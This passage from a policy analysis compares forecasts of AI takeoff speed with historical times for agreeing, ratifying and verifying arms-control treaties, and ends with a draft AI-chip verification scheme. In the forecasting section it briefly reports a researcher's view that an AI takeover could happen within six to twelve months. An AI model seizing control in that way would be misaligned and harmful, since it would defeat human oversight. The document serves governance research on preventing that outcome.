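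Anthropic's own figures support the same conclusion. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models rated it, so this standard is looser than Davidson's. Even so, if takeoff starts when AI can do 20% of AI research, it has probably started at Anthropic, or is about to. The evidence does not settle whether AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive work across the economy.

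### Forecasts after METR's assessment

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, moved the forecasts only slightly earlier, but added methods based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

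METR's assessment then caused a much bigger change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 put events five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given under a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, a milestone close to Davidson's 100% threshold. For this AI and the superhuman researcher to be so likely in the same year, the step between them would have to take only months.

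Simple extrapolations gave them a range of dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Growth in researchers' self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |

The first date becomes later if the simulations must also match an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026. The other three leave out the extra speed that further automation would bring, which suggests they are too late. But self-reported gains may be exaggerated. The agreement between the four methods is also less reassuring because they all rely on data from Anthropic or estimates about it, and an unusual year at that company could have skewed them all.

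The authors published quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely and broadly shares their concerns, thinks they went somewhat too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and says he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The same post reports that Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer, expects superintelligence by 2030.

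These dates imply a takeoff length if Anthropic's figures roughly mark the start. Takeoff would last sixteen months if it ran from August 2026, when Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research, to AI that can do all white-collar work at the end of 2027. Davidson's median for the comparable period, from 20% to 100% of AI research tasks, was 4.3 years. Counting from August 2026, that period would end around the end of 2030.

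### Longer tasks and steady progress at Google

METR also measures the length of tasks AI can complete. It times skilled people on mostly software tasks, and a model's "time horizon" is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that can be checked.

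At that rate, time horizons grow tenfold a year. A model would reach a working month of about 167 hours in roughly ten months, and a working year of 2,000 hours in just under two years. It is unclear how much of takeoff that would cover. Kokotajlo has questioned whether fully automating coding would take a horizon of one month or one of a hundred years, and the group's August update treats this uncertainty as a major weakness of forecasts based on time horizons.

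The rate has also changed surprisingly little. In METR's earlier version of the measurement, horizons doubled about every four months, and the new rate is only about 10% faster. The comparison is rough because the task set has changed, but public models show nothing close to the doubled pace that METR found inside Anthropic.

METR found that models did worse on work that calls for judgement. METR's staff did not consider any of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Companies can train models intensively on tasks that a computer can mark, such as coding and mathematics. Choosing a research direction is harder to train this way because the result may take months to become clear. In the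 AI Futures Model, AI still has to learn that kind of judgement after it automates coding. If judgement keeps lagging, the rest of takeoff could take years even if coding is fully automated in 2027.

In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, although the laboratory's newest model scored above the trend, which it credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

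By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International. Both accounts may be accurate. AI could be contributing a lot but only offsetting the growing difficulty of research, which would leave the overall rate the same. Things may also have changed at Google in a few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking more loosely than the laboratory's analysts. In any case, Google's October findings are a good reason not to assume that every leading company has doubled its pace, and METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with that.

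### Slower views

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. Adoption is usually slowest because firms have to reorganise their work, train staff and satisfy regulators. Factories, for instance, took decades to gain much from electricity because they first had to change their layout and how they managed production. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic and social effects to unfold over decades as well.

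Slow adoption by itself is compatible with a very short takeoff. AI could surpass people at nearly all cognitive work inside a few data centres while most offices continued as before. A treaty meant to prevent dangerous capabilities would have to be in place before those capabilities exist, however slowly the rest of the economy adopts them. Slow adoption would help diplomats only if AI had to be widely deployed before it could cause irreversible harm.

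Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the outside world limits progress in AI itself. Much useful knowledge comes only from trying things in real settings, where experiments take time and mistakes can have serious consequences. These limits would lengthen takeoff by any definition, and METR's results on judgement fit their argument fairly well. Kapoor was not surprised by the results and thinks much more work is needed before anyone fully understands what these systems can do. But AI research is well suited to quick automation because so much of it consists of running code and measuring the result. The acceleration at Anthropic did not require the rest of the economy to change.

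*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of a 2026 Forecasting Research Institute panel of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). The panel forecast when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert put it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

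The panel forecast when that milestone would arrive but not when takeoff would begin, so its answers don't give a takeoff length. A forecaster who expects the milestone in 2050 may think that takeoff will begin in 2049, or that it has already begun and will last 24 years. The institute also collected the answers in April and May, before METR's assessment. Forecasters' recent record is another reason to treat the dates with caution. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. However, 18 months is a short test of people forecasting over decades, and a group that was wrong about the early steps may still be right about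 how hard the last ones are.

### Four lengths for comparison

No single estimate is reliable enough to compare with treaty stages on its own, so four lengths represent the range. They start at different points. The one-year length in *AI 2027* starts when AI has automated all coding, so a government that begins work earlier, when AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks, would have more than a year even in that scenario. If it waits until AI has taken over all AI research, it would have about four months.

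The evidence from 2026 makes the shorter lengths more likely than they seemed when Davidson wrote, but most of it comes from a single company. A takeoff of ten years or more would now happen only if the recent acceleration fades or the last tasks prove much harder than the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to expect the last tasks to be much harder, but they don't estimate the time between milestones like these, so the row for the longest takeoff uses Davidson's figures.

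| Takeoff length | Source | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few months | *AI 2027*, August to December 2027 | AI can do all of a company's AI research | Superintelligence |
| One year | *AI 2027*, as Lifland and Kokotajlo describe it | AI can do all of a company's coding | Superintelligence |
| Three years | Davidson's median | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 100% |
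| Ten years or more | Davidson's own judgement, with a probability of 20% | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 100% |

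## How long do treaties take to be agreed, signed and brought into force?

How much diplomats could do in the time takeoff leaves depends partly on how quickly they can produce a binding treaty. In the inequality A + F + V < W, the time needed to produce one is A (trigger to signature) plus F (signature to entry into force). Both have a long historical record, although nearly all of it concerns weapons, trade and the environment.

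### Guest's estimate of four years

Oliver Guest, who coined the term "risk awareness moment", estimated A for an AI agreement in a second 2023 study. Under the agreement, which Guest calls CHARTS, the United States, its allies and China would ban training runs likely to produce powerful AI with harmful aims. Monitoring built into chips, on-site inspections and limits on chip exports would support the ban.

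Guest first looked at how long past agreements took, sorted them into five groups and weighted each group by its relevance. The last column shows each group's mean multiplied by its weight.

| Past agreements | Weight | Mean time (years) | Contribution (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| First agreements on main categories of nuclear weapons (SALT I, INF, NPT) | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
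| Safeguards agreements between richer countries and the IAEA | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| Total | 100% | | 4.54 |

The total matches Guest's figure of about 4.5 years, but two-fifths of it comes from the safeguards agreements. The other four contributions add up to 2.66 years and carry 80% of the weight. Rescaling their weights to 100% gives 2.66 ÷ 0.8, or about 3.3 years.

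Under a safeguards agreement, a country without nuclear weapons lets inspectors from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, check its civil nuclear industry. Guest timed these agreements from when a country joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) to when its agreement took effect. The 9.4-year figure therefore includes ratification, while the times for the other groups end at signature.

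The safeguards agreements arguably belong in the average. They are the only group made up of agreements that open a valuable civilian industry to foreign inspectors, as an AI treaty would have to do. The NPT also gave its members at most about two years to bring these agreements into force, so a mean of 9.4 years shows how far governments can overrun a deadline they have accepted. But most of these countries had little reason to hurry, and they were filling in the details of an existing treaty. 3.3 years is probably the better starting point for estimating how long frightened governments would need to sign a main text.

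The remaining groups overlap, since SALT I appears in two of them and the last group is a subset of the one before. 90% of the weighted distribution falls between 2.1 and 9.4 years, and Guest notes that the overlap makes this spread look narrower than it is. The starting points also differ, with the two nuclear groups timed from the start of formal talks and the two multilateral groups from the first written proposal.

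Guest then adjusted the historical average for how AI would differ. The largest adjustment was for motivation. Leaders who feared a catastrophe would probably negotiate faster than those who made most past agreements, although they might also stall while learning which safety measures worked best. Guest made a medium adjustment for better technology, such as language models that could suggest compromises, and a small one for work that advocates could do in advance. Guest also made two small adjustments in the other direction, because AI is somewhat harder to verify than nuclear weapons and because countries have made fewer international agreements since the Cold War.

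Guest estimated that it would take about four years to get from a risk awareness moment to signature, with a 90% interval of two to eight years. This includes the months Guest expected it to take to start talks. Four years is slightly shorter than the 4.5-year average, as one would expect if fear speeds up diplomacy. But it is longer than the 3.3-year baseline that leaves out the safeguards agreements, so someone who uses that baseline and accepts Guest's other reasoning should expect closer to three years.

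A follow-up essay, *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and CHARTS*, started with a guess of one to two years, especially if leaders agreed in principle first and settled the details later. It then adopted Guest's estimate of four years because Guest had done more research, so it is not a second independent estimate.

For F, Guest gave a 70% chance that, within six months of signature, the agreement would be completely in force or countries would mostly be following it informally. Governments worried enough to sign would want protection at once, and might start complying during the talks to show good faith. Guest had thought less about this figure and could imagine revising it to anywhere between 40% and 80% after further work. A long delay would most likely happen because some countries refused to act without rigorous verification, and that verification took a long time to set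 up.

### Nine treaties and their dates

The table lists individual treaties because averages hide the differences between them. It covers six nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, some of which also include other countries. It also covers the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

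| Treaty | Start of formal talks | Agreement in principle | Signature | Entry into force | Talks to signature | Signature to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Oct 1958 | None | Aug 1963 | Oct 1963 | 4 years 9 months | 2 months |
| NPT | Aug 1965 | End of 1966, in private | July 1968 | Mar 1970 | 2 years 10 months | 1 year 8 months |
| SALT I | Nov 1969 | May 1971 | May 1972 | Oct 1972 | 2 years 6 months | 4 months |
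| INF | Nov 1981 | Oct 1986 | Dec 1987 | June 1988 | 6 years | 6 months |
| START I | June 1982 | Oct 1986 | July 1991 | Dec 1994 | 9 years 1 month | 3 years 4 months |
| New START | May 2009 | July 2009 | Apr 2010 | Feb 2011 | 11 months | 10 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | None | Jan 1993 | Apr 1997 | About 13 years | 4 years 3 months |
| Montreal Protocol | Dec 1986 | None | Sept 1987 | Jan 1989 | 9 months | 1 year 3 months |
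| Comprehensive Test Ban | Jan 1994 | None | Sept 1996 | Not in force | 2 years 8 months | 30 years so far |

The median time from the start of talks to signature is just under three years, and the mean is 4.7 years. The long negotiations over START I and chemical weapons account for most of the difference. These are nine well-known cases and not a random sample, but the results are much like those for Guest's groups.

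A treaty's signing has a clear date, but the start of its negotiation is partly a matter of choice. The US Department of Defense dates preliminary INF discussions to autumn 1980, but UPI (1987) reported on the day of signature that the treaty had taken six years, which fits the start of formal talks in November 1981. The start of the NPT negotiations is harder to date. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* describes a unanimous 1961 UN resolution, proposed by Ireland, that called for such a treaty. The United States submitted the first draft in August 1965.

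The three treaties in Guest's second group average 3.8 years if the NPT is counted from the later date, close to Guest's 3.9. Counting the NPT from the Irish resolution instead would raise the average to about five years. If the Limited Test Ban Treaty is also counted from the first proposals in 1955, the median for all nine treaties doubles to six years.

### The years before a quick negotiation

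The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, is a precedent for fast diplomacy. It took under three months from the opening of the Moscow talks to entry into force. American, British and Soviet negotiators met on 15 July 1963 and initialled a text ten days later. Their governments signed it on 5 August, and it entered into force on 10 October.

But by then governments had been working on a test ban for eight years, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. They disagreed mainly about how to detect secret underground tests. The Soviet Union would allow no more than three inspections a year and rejected the American minimum of seven. The two sides also argued over who would run the monitoring stations and whether a government could veto an inspection. The three powers met in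 Geneva almost continuously from October 1958 to January 1962 and adjourned without a treaty.

A narrower treaty broke the deadlock. On 2 July 1963 the Soviet leader Khrushchev called for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where both sides agreed they could already detect violations. The Soviet Union had turned down a similar British and American offer the year before. Once underground tests were excluded, the negotiators, who knew each other's positions very well, had little left to settle. A treaty that also banned underground tests was not signed for another 33 years.

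An AI agreement could be similarly quick if it covered only what governments could already check. Such an agreement might be a bad one if it left out the most dangerous work. The 1963 treaty let the nuclear powers continue testing underground.

The same talks also produced restraint much faster than they produced a treaty. From November 1958 the three negotiating powers stopped testing for almost three years without any treaty, while France, which was not part of the arrangement, carried out its first four tests. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. The United States followed within two weeks. This supports Guest's view that governments can start to comply before they are legally bound, but it also shows that they may stop complying with little notice.

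The two quickest formal negotiations in the table also relied on earlier work. New START replaced START I, so its negotiators already had agreed definitions and fifteen years of inspection experience. They also had a deadline, because START I was due to expire in December 2009, and they missed it by four months. The Montreal Protocol added specific limits to the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which governments had adopted in 1985 after three years of talks. No comparable treaty on advanced AI exists to build on.

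Getting rivals to start talks can take longer than the talks themselves. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) took two and a half years. But according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, the United States suggested exploring a freeze on strategic weapons in January 1964, almost six years before the talks opened. An attempt to start them in 1967 failed. In July 1968 President Johnson announced that both sides were ready, but in August the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not begin until November 1969.

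Guest's assumption that talks on AI would begin within months is one of the more optimistic parts of the estimate, because rivals that both want an agreement can still lose more than a year to an unrelated crisis. This doesn't disprove the assumption, though, because Guest was describing governments that already feared a catastrophe.

Treaty times are harder to interpret when measured from public alarm instead of from the start of talks. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini atoll was almost twice as powerful as expected and gave the crew of a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness. In October 1962 the two superpowers came close to nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. The time to the Limited Test Ban Treaty could be measured from either event, and it was signed more than nine years after the first but less than ten months after the second. The Montreal Protocol was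 signed two years and four months after the first scientific report of the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985.

Diplomacy looks fast when it is timed from the last alarm before a treaty, but that alarm can only be identified in hindsight. A government in the middle of negotiations cannot know whether agreement is about nine years away, as the Partial Test Ban Treaty was in 1954, or about one year away, as it was in 1962.

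### From agreement in principle to a full text

Leaders can agree on a treaty's main terms long before diplomats finish the text. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to limit each side's strategic forces to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. START I kept both limits but was not signed until almost five years after the summit. The INF Treaty, which they also discussed at Reykjavik, was signed after fourteen months.

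SALT I was signed one year after the main deadlock in the talks ended. The two sides had disagreed over whether to limit offensive missiles as well as defences against them, and on 20 May 1971 Washington and Moscow announced that they would place some limits on both. *SALT I, 1969–1972*, the U.S. Department of State's official record, describes six more months of "narrowing the issues", from October 1971 to April 1972, followed by a secret trip to Moscow by Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, before the summit at which the leaders signed.

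American and Soviet negotiators tentatively agreed on the NPT's central ban in a few months of private talks in late 1966. The United States then had to reassure its NATO allies, who wanted to know what the treaty meant for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The two superpowers presented identical drafts in August 1967. Countries without nuclear weapons asked for further changes, including better access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks, and the seventh version of the text went to the UN for approval. An AI deal between the United States and China could go through a similar stage if the two countries asked others to accept limits they had not helped write.

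Countries can keep competing while they negotiate. During the SALT I years, the number of Soviet land-based intercontinental missiles grew from about 1,000 to about 1,500, and the number of submarine-based launchers quadrupled. The 1972 agreement froze launchers at roughly the levels they had reached, with some room for more on submarines. A negotiation of the same length would take up most of a three-year takeoff, and a freeze signed at the end would set the limit at far more capable AI than existed when talks began. An agreement in principle therefore helps more if it comes with an immediate pause, as happened with the testing moratorium.

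*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) examined a random sample of agreements on different subjects and found that those without a fixed end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with an end date or an otherwise short expected life. One likely reason is that governments can accept an imperfect deal more easily if it will soon expire. But governments may also prefer temporary agreements for easier subjects, in which case adding an expiry date to a difficult treaty would save less time than the comparison suggests.

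SALT I offers only mixed support. Its limits on offensive missiles lasted five years and its limits on missile defences had no end date, yet negotiators finished both on the same day.

Who makes the first proposal may also affect how long negotiations take. *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011), a study of 168 multilateral agreements, found that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, security negotiations lasted longer and negotiations on other subjects were shorter. This is an argument for having a government, rather than the UN, propose the first draft of an AI treaty, but a weak one, because international organisations may step in mainly when governments are already stuck.

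### Ratification and entry-into-force clauses

Three of the nine treaties (the Limited Test Ban Treaty, SALT I and INF) entered into force within six months of signature. Each needed ratification by only two or three governments. Three of nine is well below Guest's 70%, but Guest would also count an agreement that countries mostly followed before it was legally binding.

START I partly meets this looser standard. According to FAS's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)*, both sides began eliminating missiles and bombers well before they expected the treaty to enter into force, and started showing each other their weapons two months after signature. The Comprehensive Test Ban comes closer to meeting it. According to *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have carried out nuclear test explosions since 1996, and none of them had signed. Adding these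 two treaties brings the total to five out of nine, which is still below 70% but within the range Guest considered possible.

Domestic politics can slow ratification even when few governments are involved. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. The Limited Test Ban Treaty passed by 80 votes to 19 after almost three weeks of floor debate. New START took more than eight months and over 20 hearings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016), and passed by 71 votes to 26. It would have failed if seven of its supporters had voted against it. The Senate stopped making progress on the NPT after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, which also delayed SALT. Senators approved the treaty in March 1969, and the United States formally ratified it a year later.

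Guest thought there was at least a 40% chance that an AI agreement would begin as something less formal than a treaty, such as an executive agreement, which a president can make without a two-thirds vote. That could shorten F by months. But a later president could abandon it more easily, and other governments would consider that before giving up anything valuable in return.

Five months after START I was signed, the Soviet Union unexpectedly broke up, leaving strategic nuclear weapons in four countries. The treaty could not enter into force until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had ratified it and joined the NPT as countries without nuclear weapons. An AI treaty could be delayed in a similar way if new companies or countries reached the frontier of AI development between signature and entry into force.

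With more parties, the wording of the entry-into-force clause matters more. Negotiators have used several designs:

| Treaty | Who had to ratify | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | The United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and 40 others | In force after 20 months, without France or China |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 states, followed by a wait of 180 days | In force after 51 months |
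| Montreal Protocol | At least 11 parties with two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals | In force on the planned date, after 15 months |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | All 44 states on a list, followed by a wait of 180 days | Not in force after 30 years |

The test ban's list consists of the countries that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time. The aim was to include every country that might be able to build a bomb, so that none could stay outside while the others gave up testing. But the list also lets any one of them block the treaty. President Clinton sent the treaty to the US Senate in 1997, and the Senate rejected it in October 1999 (Nikitin 2016, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*). Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

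By contrast, the NPT's clause let the treaty enter into force with 43 parties, even though two of the five countries that then had nuclear weapons were missing, according to the U.S. Delegation to the 2010 NPT Review Conference's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010). The NPT could work without them because its main purpose was to stop more countries from getting the bomb. A ban on superintelligence could not work nearly as well if an AI power were missing, since one developer outside it might be enough to cause the catastrophe.

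The Montreal Protocol's entry-into-force clause may be the most useful model for AI. It based its threshold on members' share of world consumption of the harmful chemicals, and did not name any country whose ratification was required. An AI treaty could base its threshold on members' share of the world's advanced chips. But if one country held more than a third of those chips, a two-thirds threshold would still give it a veto in practice. A well-written clause can stop less important countries from delaying the treaty, but it cannot make the treaty effective without the leading AI powers.

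More deadlines start when a treaty enters into force. INF gave the two sides three years to destroy their missiles, and New START gave them seven years to make its reductions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an example text for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, gives governments 120 days to find all large groups of AI chips in their territory and move them to declared sites. That is much less time than most arms control treaties allow, which seems right for AI but has little precedent. If governments missed this deadline, the ban could be legally binding for some time before anyone knew where all the chips were.

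### Negotiations that never finished

All of these averages cover only agreements that governments eventually signed. A failed negotiation has no signature date, so it drops out of the data. This selection bias makes treaties look quicker and more reliable than a government about to start negotiating should expect.

Averages of how long treaties take leave out proposals that were never agreed, including some of the closest parallels to AI. The Baruch Plan of 1946 was probably the most serious attempt so far to control a dangerous new technology before it spread. In it, the United States proposed to put all nuclear resources under international ownership and control. Governments never agreed on the plan, and by 1964 the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China had all tested nuclear weapons.

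The larger datasets have the same gap. Gilligan and Simonelli's *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* introduced data on the negotiation of 170 agreements, and the two multilateral groups that carry half the weight in Guest's average rely on data that Simonelli compiled. Moser and Rose's *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* measured the length of talks that led to 88 regional trade agreements. It opens with the Doha Round of world trade talks, which had already lasted more than ten years with no end in sight and so had no final duration to include.

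The table of nine treaties has a small version of this problem. Among the eight that entered into force, the median wait after signature was about 13 months. Including the Comprehensive Test Ban, which has not entered into force, as the longest wait raises the median only to about 15 months. The mean is about a year and a half for the eight, but the mean for all nine has no final value because it rises with every year the Comprehensive Test Ban remains out of force. Choosing famous treaties also leaves out ones like SALT II, which the two superpowers signed in 1979. President Carter withdrew it from the Senate's consideration after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and it never entered into force.

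Failed negotiations are often hard to distinguish from unfinished ones. An observer in early 1962 could reasonably have counted the test-ban talks as a failure, but they produced a treaty eighteen months later. A better method would follow every attempt from its start and record how many had succeeded after one year, two years and so on, keeping unfinished attempts in the total. Guest looked hard for data on how often proposed agreements happen and found none.

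Guest dealt with this by estimating the chance of success separately. The estimate assumes that officials and the public in both the United States and China are alarmed, and that at least ten people work full-time to promote the agreement. Guest put the chance that the United States and some allies would then agree among themselves on what they wanted at 60%, and the chance that this would lead to serious talks with China at 70%. The chance of both is therefore about 40%. The four-year estimate applies only if both happen, so on Guest's figures the chance of a signed agreement within four years of the alarm is about 20%, before allowing for a catastrophe during the talks.

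Guest says those percentages are personal judgements. The second covers only the start of serious talks, which Guest defines as talks that would eventually succeed if nothing irreversible happened first. Many real negotiations look serious and fail anyway, so talks that have begun may not be the kind that would take four years.

Other features of the record make treaties look slower than they need to be. The recorded times include long periods when nobody was negotiating. The Soviet delegation walked out of the INF talks in November 1983, for example, and formal talks didn't resume until March 1985, which accounts for about sixteen months of the six years. Most past governments also had less reason to hurry than governments facing a takeoff would have. These points support the lower half of Guest's range for countries determined to reach a deal, but they don't make it more likely that rivals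 will become determined at the same time.

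## How long would it take before an AI agreement could be verified?

A treaty binds its parties once it enters into force, but they can rely on it only once they can check on each other. In the inequality A + F + V < W, V is the time from entry into force until those checks work. It depends on how long it takes engineers to develop the tools, technicians to install them, and governments to set up a body with trained inspectors and the right to enter foreign sites.

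Development and the setting up of the body can go on at the same time. Installation usually has to wait for both, because a technician needs a finished device and permission to enter the building. If D is the time for development, B the time to set up the body and I the time for installation, the whole process takes

**max(D, B) + I**

counted from the start of preparations. V is only the part that remains when the treaty enters into force. A V of one month could mean that verification was easy, or that governments had spent years preparing for it.

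### First inspections under earlier treaties

Inspections began soon after both the INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, but the time from signature to the start of inspections differed greatly between the two treaties.

| Treaty | Signature to entry into force | Entry into force to first inspections | Signature to first inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF | 6 months | 1 month | 7 months |
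| Chemical Weapons Convention | 4 years 3 months | 1 to 2 months | 4 years 5 months |

The INF Treaty allowed inspections from 30 days after it entered into force, and American inspectors arrived in the Soviet Union that day, 1 July 1988. Each side then had 60 days to visit the other's declared sites, so V was one month to the first inspection and three months to a complete first check. The inspectors needed little new technology because they mainly had to count and measure missiles at known places, but they did need an organisation. The United States created its On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988, a few weeks after signature, and the agency spent the following months recruiting and training.

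The Chemical Weapons Convention took much longer to prepare for. Its signatories set up a preparatory commission in The Hague in early 1993, and the commission had more than four years to write procedures, buy equipment and train inspectors. The first inspections took place in June 1997.

In both cases V was short because most of the work happened during F. Frightened governments might try to bring an AI treaty into force within weeks of signing it. F would then be very short, but V would be longer, because inspectors would still need training and procedures. If the INF Treaty had taken effect on the day it was signed, the first inspections would probably still have been months away. F + V is therefore a better guide than V alone, and it was seven months in one case and almost four and a half years in the other.

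Verification can take longer to begin when each country has to negotiate its own terms of access, as with the IAEA's safeguards agreements, which took an average of 9.4 years.

### The low-technology route and MIRI's draft agreement

For AI, the quickest way to start is to send inspectors into data centres. They could count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this could begin immediately if governments granted access. D would then be close to zero, and the time would depend on B and I.

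The most detailed timetable for this route comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. In November 2025 its staff published a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, and any run above 10^22 would need its approval. Every large group of AI chips would have to be kept at a declared site under observation. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

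The articles set these deadlines:

| Obligation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Find all large groups of chips, move them to declared sites and submit a register | 120 days after entry into force |
| Update the register | Every 90 days |
| Give notice before moving chips | 14 days |
| Open a suspected site after the coalition's council orders an inspection | 24 hours |
| Acknowledge another party's concern, then explain | 36 hours, then 5 days |
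| Get the council's approval for an urgent change to the technical limits | 30 days |
| Hold the first review conference | 3 years |
| Give notice of withdrawal | 12 months |

The draft allows five days for an explanation, half as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. A suspected site must be opened within 24 hours, but that period starts only when the council has agreed to the inspection. The United States and China would at first be the council's only members, and both would have to consent. The draft sets no time limit for their decision.

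An appendix to the draft breaks the search for chips into steps, starting with the largest clusters. The table compares the appendix's deadlines with the time a cluster of each size would need for a training run of 10^24 operations.

| Cluster size, in H100 equivalents | Time to complete a forbidden run | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
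| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The two columns nearly match, except at the very top. Most clusters would come under observation around the time they could first have finished a forbidden run, which is a sensible way to set the pace of verification. The draft therefore has no single V. A few large facilities hold the great majority of AI chips, so the first ten days would probably cover most of the world's AI computing power. Covering every cluster of 100 chips would take more than three months, and covering every cluster of 16 would take two years.

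The last step doesn't fit the draft's articles, which give governments 120 days to find and move every cluster of more than 16 chips. The two-year figure seems more realistic. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with 10,000 chips, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Moving the chips may also take longer than finding them. Large data centres could stay where they are, but the owners of small clusters would have to move their chips into monitored buildings, and someone might have to build the extra space first.

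Much of the work comes before Day 1 of this schedule. The appendix assumes that when the treaty enters into force, governments are already tracking clusters above 1,000 chips, have prepared buildings to receive relocated clusters, and have trained their staff. Companies that see the treaty coming may have installed the cameras themselves, leaving inspectors only to check them. In terms of the formula, B is over by Day 1, and so is much of I. The draft also leaves many definitions and monitoring methods to annexes that negotiators would have to write, and it describes its numbers as guesses.

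Judging by the INF Treaty, preparation would take at least about six months. That was the time needed for two governments to inspect military sites whose locations they had exchanged. As under that treaty, the draft would shorten preparation by having the United States and China each run their own verification, building on their existing intelligence agencies, instead of waiting for a new international body to become fully competent. But the coalition would also need its own technical body, and inspectors in the data centres at all times. Large-scale precedents for this exist. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and the IAEA monitors nuclear sites around the world with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Both organisations built up those systems over decades.

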